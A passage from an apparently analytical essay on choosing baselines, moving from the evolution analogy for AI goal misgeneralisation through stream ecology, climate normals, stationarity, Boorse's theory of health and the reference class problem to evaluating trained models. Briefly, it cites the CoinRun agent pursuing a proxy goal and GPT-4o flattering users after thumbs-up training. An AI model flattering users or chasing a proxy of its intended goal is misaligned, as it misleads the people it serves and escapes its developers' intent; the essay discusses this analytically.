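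Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on how genes build brains, only on the general point that selecting for results leaves open which motives produce them. The CoinRun agent is a non-biological example of this, since gradient descent trained it with rewards for getting the coin and it learned to run right. Pope's side can answer that a small change to the training levels largely corrected the agent, and that evolution had no developer to notice the problem and make such a change. This answer applies only to problems that developers notice before they matter.

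Writers also dispute whether evolution failed at all. Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that humans are a great success by the standard of spreading genes, because there are over eight billion of them. Soares had already argued that people do not try to maximise their number of descendants, and would have far more if they did. Both claims can be true under Egeland's two senses of mismatch. The human population has grown enormously, so human desires have not been maladaptive overall in the absolute sense, though people leave fewer descendants than they could. In the many countries where people now have too few children to replace themselves, their desires may be maladaptive even in the absolute sense.

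The analogy is therefore better used as Morris uses mismatch in medicine, as a source of hypotheses to test. The example of low-energy sweeteners suggests that an AI system may pursue something that accompanied reward in training, but it cannot show how often gradient descent produces such systems. Researchers can study that by training many models, varying what accompanies the reward, and counting how many pursue the wrong thing.

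## Criticism of baselines in ecology, climate science and medicine

Evolutionary psychologists argue about an ancestral environment that nobody can observe. Ecologists, climate scientists and doctors can measure much more of their baselines, yet they have had similar arguments. This is partly because a baseline can be *descriptive*, recording how things are or were, or *normative*, setting how they ought to be. "This stream had 40 insect species in 1900" is a description, and "this stream should have 40 insect species" is a norm. Records from 1900 can confirm the description, but they can't establish the norm.

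### Four references for one stream

Biologists often judge a stream by its insects, because mayflies and similar species die out when the water becomes too warm, silty or polluted. A cold mountain stream and a slow lowland one naturally have different insects, so biologists compare each stream with a "reference condition". Stoddard, Larsen and colleagues (2006) complained in *Setting Expectations for the Ecological Condition of Streams* that other biologists used this term for several different things. They proposed keeping it for streams in a natural or nearly natural state, and distinguished four conditions that people had been confusing with one another.

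In an invented example, a stream scores 55 out of 100 on an index of insect life, and a regulator passes any stream that scores at least 75% of the reference score.

| Condition | What it describes | Reference score | Pass mark | Stream scoring 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally disturbed | Streams without significant human disturbance | 90 | 67.5 | Fails |
| Historical | Streams at a chosen date, here before intensive farming | 80 | 60 | Fails |
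| Best attainable | What the region's best streams would become under the best possible management | 70 | 52.5 | Passes |
| Least disturbed | The best streams that exist in the region today | 60 | 45 | Passes |

Two biologists using different references could both count the stream's insects correctly and still disagree about whether it is degraded or healthy. Each reference also requires further choices. An ecologist who uses the historical condition has to pick a date, and a stream may already have lost its beavers by 1850. The best attainable condition depends on which changes in farming count as possible, so it is partly a judgement about what people should be willing to do. The other three are descriptions, and they become norms only when a regulator sets a pass mark.

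The least disturbed condition is the easiest to measure, because the streams still exist and can be sampled, but it changes when the region does. Suppose farming spreads for twenty years, the score of the best remaining streams falls from 60 to 48, and the score of the stream being assessed falls from 55 to 44. That stream scores 92% of the reference both before and after, so a report that gives only the percentage would show no decline.

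### Shifting baselines

The marine biologist Daniel Pauly described the same effect in fisheries research in his essay *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the baseline, so the next generation treats smaller stocks as normal. If a stock shrinks by 2% a year, a scientist sees it lose 45% over a 30-year career. After three careers in succession, 84% of the fish are gone, but no scientist has measured a loss of more than 45%.

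Pauly wanted scientists to use old accounts that they usually dismiss as anecdotes. In the 1920s, for example, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, because nobody would buy them. The story shows that tuna were once a nuisance there, although it gives no population estimate. Pauly pointed out that astronomers, by contrast, have found ways to use very old records of comets and supernovae.

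Such accounts have their own bias, since people may remember and retell the biggest catches. Pauly described one way careful observers could miss a large decline, but he did not measure how far scientists' baselines had moved or establish how often observers had missed such declines.

### Thirty-year normals

Climate scientists have had to decide openly when a baseline should move. A *climate normal* is an average of temperature, rainfall or another climate variable over a long period, usually 30 years. People use normals both as a benchmark for current observations and as a prediction of the conditions a place is likely to have, according to the World Meteorological Organization's guidelines (WMO, 2017). Meteorologists first recommended 30 years largely because they mostly had only that much data to summarise.

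When the climate has a trend, the two uses place different requirements on a normal. Arguez and Vose (2011), in *The Definition of the Standard WMO Climate Normal*, identify the key problem as using normals calculated from the past to plan for the future. An average for 1991–2020 best describes the middle of that period, around the end of 2005. If a town warms by 0.03 °C a year, 2021 should be about 0.5 °C warmer than this normal and 2030 about 0.7 °C warmer, even if both are ordinary years for their time.

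A shorter average follows the trend more closely but is more easily thrown off by a few odd years. Suppose the town's yearly temperatures vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. If we use the average of the last n years to predict next year's expected temperature, the mean squared error is

0.8²/n + (0.03 × (n + 1)/2)².

The first term comes from random variation in the n years, and the second arises because their midpoint is (n + 1)/2 years before the year we want to predict. The sum is smallest at 11 years, with a typical error of 0.30 °C, compared with 0.49 °C for 30 years. Without the trend, 30 years would be better than 11, with a typical error of 0.15 °C instead of 0.24 °C. These figures are invented, but they are in line with work that Arguez and Vose cite, which found that the best averaging period in the United States was ten years for temperature and 15 for rain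 and snow. For places with almost no trend, the best period is usually longer than 30 years.

For comparisons over time, Arguez and Vose recommend the opposite, a reference that scientists rarely or never update. If the town has warmed steadily since 1961, the expected temperature in 2021 is 0.8 °C above the 1981–2010 normal but only 0.5 °C above the 1991–2020 normal, so switching normals makes the same year look 0.3 °C less unusual.

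The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses different reference periods for different purposes. *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (WMO, 2021) recommends updating the 30-year climate normal every ten years, because people use it for decisions such as forecasting energy demand and choosing crops. For monitoring long-term change, it keeps the 1961–1990 period fixed. For the Paris Agreement's temperature targets, it uses 1850–1900 as the pre-industrial reference, and 2020 was about 1.2 °C warmer than that. The first two references are descriptive, but the third becomes part of a norm when governments agree on how far above it the temperature may go.

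### The argument over stationarity

Predicting the future from the past relies on *stationarity*, the assumption that a probability distribution, such as that of a river's yearly flood peak, stays the same over time. Engineers can then estimate the distribution from old measurements. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that climate change had made this assumption unfit to be the default in water planning. Natural systems no longer fluctuate within an unchanging range, so past extremes are a poor guide to future ones.

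The assumption matters most for structures that last for decades. Suppose a town builds a levee that has a 1% yearly chance of being overtopped by a flood. If that chance stays the same, the levee has a 40% chance of being overtopped at least once in 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1% to 3% over those 50 years, the 40% becomes 64%.

Critics answered that the measurements did not show stationarity had ended. Inkstain's *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?* (2009) describes how Gabriele Villarini and colleagues ran an elaborate set of statistical tests on flood peaks in 50 American rivers and found no clear sign that stationarity had ended. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, added that some stationary processes have long memory. In such a process, a wet year makes further wet years more likely, sometimes for decades, so a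 short record can seem to contain a trend when the process has none.

Others objected to the concept itself. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, argue that stationarity is a property of models and that real rivers are neither stationary nor nonstationary. They split a process into two parts,

x_t = d_t + v_t,

where v_t is random and has a fixed distribution. If d_t is a known function of time, such as a steady rise, the process is nonstationary. But if nobody can predict how d_t will change, a modeller should treat it as random too, and the whole process may then be stationary even though the river keeps changing. The camera-trap team that defined its distribution as the whole region made a similar move when it treated the new cameras as ordinary variation. For changes that are understood, such as the growth of a city, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari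 would adjust the old measurements to match future conditions and then use a stationary model. This is close in spirit to reweighting one hospital's patients to match another's.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) agree in their reply, *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, that a model needs a stationary random part. Their claim was about the quantity that planners care about, such as a river's yearly flow, which combines that part with a changing one. They also agree that observations alone can rarely prove a trend, but they think the greater danger is missing a real one. If flood peaks rose by 0.2% of their average each year and varied randomly by 30%, a standard test on 50 years of independent measurements would miss the trend about nine times in ten. They argue that because physics gives good reason to expect warming to alter the water cycle, failing to detect the change is weak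 evidence against it.

Some critics suggested keeping a stationary model but allowing for more uncertainty in future. Milly and colleagues also saw this as a concession, because a distribution that widens over time is nonstationary by definition. The critics still have a strong practical point. A nonstationary model has more quantities to estimate, often from the same short record, and Milly and colleagues concede that hydrologists have not yet found a suitable replacement for the assumption of stationarity.

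### Health as normal function

Medicine needs a reference to separate disease from ordinary variation. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed one that he meant to be purely descriptive. In his account, a part of the body functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction as much as is statistically typical in its *reference class*, which he defines as an age group of one sex of a species. Disease is a state that reduces some function below typical efficiency, and health is the absence of disease.

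The choice of reference class affects whether someone counts as healthy. Suppose that kidneys typically filter 115 millilitres of fluid a minute in women of 25 and 75 millilitres in women of 75. A 75-year-old woman whose kidneys filter 75 millilitres a minute is healthy compared with women her age, but would count as impaired compared with all adult women.

In *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007), the philosopher Elselijn Kingma asked what justifies Boorse's classes. A heavy drinker's damaged liver may work as well as the typical liver among heavy drinkers of the same age and sex. To count it as diseased, Boorse has to reject "heavy drinkers" as a class while accepting "women of 75". Kingma argued that no fact about statistics or biology makes one set of classes the right one. If people choose classes to match their existing judgements about who is ill, those judgements determine the classes,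 and the rest of the account only repeats them.

Boorse's definition suggests a reply, since it requires a reference class to be a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. Men and women can be separate reference classes because their bodies differ in design, but heavy drinkers cannot, because their livers have the same design as everyone else's and have been damaged by alcohol. This works well for livers but less well for ageing. Requiring a uniform design does not settle whether weaker kidneys at 75 are part of the human design or damage that nearly everyone suffers, so someone has to decide.

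A defender can also say that Boorse was describing the concept doctors already use, and that once doctors have fixed the classes, whether a kidney functions below the typical level is a matter of fact. Kingma can accept this. Boorse's account would then be descriptive within a class, but it could not show that medicine's classes are free of values.

Boorse recognised another difficulty with using typical function as the standard. Nearly everyone may have some tooth decay, so decayed teeth can be statistically normal. He therefore also counted as disease any limitation on function that the environment causes. This correctly classifies tooth decay as disease, but only by adding a rule about causes to the statistical standard.

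### The reference class problem in probability

Kingma's objection resembles an older problem about probability. A person belongs to many groups at once, and the groups often suggest different risks. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, state it formally, adapting a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek. The problem arises when a case e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and

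Pr(outcome | S₁) ≠ Pr(outcome | S₂).

Suppose heart disease develops within ten years in 5% of marathon runners and 20% of people whose fathers had early heart attacks. A runner whose father had an early heart attack belongs to both groups. A doctor could look only at people who belong to both, but her records may contain just three of them. If she keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only the runner, whose future she doesn't know.

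A court faced this problem when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, whom officers had caught at New York's JFK airport with 103 heroin-filled balloons in his digestive tract. The court had to estimate how much heroin he had carried over possibly eight trips. A government statistician used data on Nigerian drug smugglers caught at that airport between the dates of his first and last known trips. Chang and colleagues point out that Shonubi also belonged to the class of drug smugglers caught anywhere and, because of his job, to the class of toll booth operators.

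The choice also affects medical treatment. Chang and colleagues cite a comparison of three validated heart disease risk scores that use similar factors but come from different datasets. Guidelines recommended aspirin for patients at high risk and not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might have received it, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Hájek argued that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as frequency in a group. He proposed treating conditional probability, the probability of an outcome given some stated condition, as the basic notion. The runner then has one risk given that she runs and another given her father's illness. Both can be correct, so there is no single true risk to find, but the doctor still has to decide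 which one to act on.

Chang and colleagues propose using data to settle such disagreements, with an algorithm called Reconcile. Suppose two scores are about equally accurate overall, but for one group of 1,000 patients the first gives an average risk of 20% and the second gives 10%. If 120 of these patients (12%) fall ill, the first score is on average 8 points too high for the group. Lowering it by that amount for these patients makes it more accurate and brings it closer to the second. An analyst can repeat this process until the scores seldom disagree by much.

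This is an advance when the population is settled, because nobody has to decide which score's groups are the right ones. But the definition Chang and colleagues use starts with a fixed population and a distribution over it. Two hospitals with different populations could each reconcile their scores perfectly and still give the same runner different risks. The algorithm therefore helps least with choosing the population.

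### What carries over to trained models

Calling a model "degraded", like calling a stream degraded, is incomplete without saying what it is being compared with. Suppose a company's chatbot resolves 80% of customers' questions, while its previous version resolved 84%, the best rival resolves 75% and the company's staff resolve 90%. The chatbot is worse than its previous version, better than its rivals and worse than the staff. A training distribution differs from a reference stream, though, because it is a set of conditions that gives an error rate only for a particular model and loss, while a reference stream is itself a stream with its own score. The training distribution also shaped the model, whereas a reference stream doesn't affect the streams that biologists compare with it.

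Developers who retrain on recent data can create a shifting baseline. Suppose a hospital retrains a diagnostic model every year and investigates only if the error rate is more than two percentage points above the previous year's. If the rate rises by one point a year, it can go from 8% to 18% in a decade without an investigation. An alarm based on distance from the training data may also miss the rise, because each retraining brings that distance back towards zero, even if the new records contain worse diagnoses than the old ones.

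WMO's practice suggests keeping a fixed set of old cases to reveal long-term decline, along with a recent sample to forecast next year's errors. The hospital can save the first model and its test cases and rerun both, whereas Pauly's scientists could not go back and count the fish again. But it has to check that the old answers are still correct, since a newer model may score badly on them only because medical practice has improved. Updating a climate normal doesn't change the weather, but retraining changes the model, so an update that hides a decline can sometimes reverse it.

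Boorse's approach would judge a model against others of its kind. A developer might say that her model invents no more references than is normal for its size. She would then face Kingma's question about why size is the right class. If nearly all models of that size invent references, the comparison also makes a common fault look healthy. The comparison is weaker here than in medicine, because members of a species share a design that changes slowly, while developers may replace a model's design within a year.

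A model that matches its training data can still behave badly. Suppose 2% of the replies in a collection of forum posts are abusive. Under the usual loss for language models, a model that gives abuse a 2% probability has an average loss of 0.14 bits per reply on the choice between abusive and civil. A model that gives abuse a 0.01% probability is almost never abusive, but its loss is 0.27 bits, so it is the worse model by the standard of pretraining.

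Ecologists can argue that a natural stream is a good one, but nobody would make that argument for the forum posts in pretraining data. The contrast is weaker for post-training data, because developers choose many of the examples to show what a model should do. Post-training data can still encourage behavior that developers don't want. For example, the thumbs-up ratings used in GPT-4o's post-training may have helped make it flatter its users.
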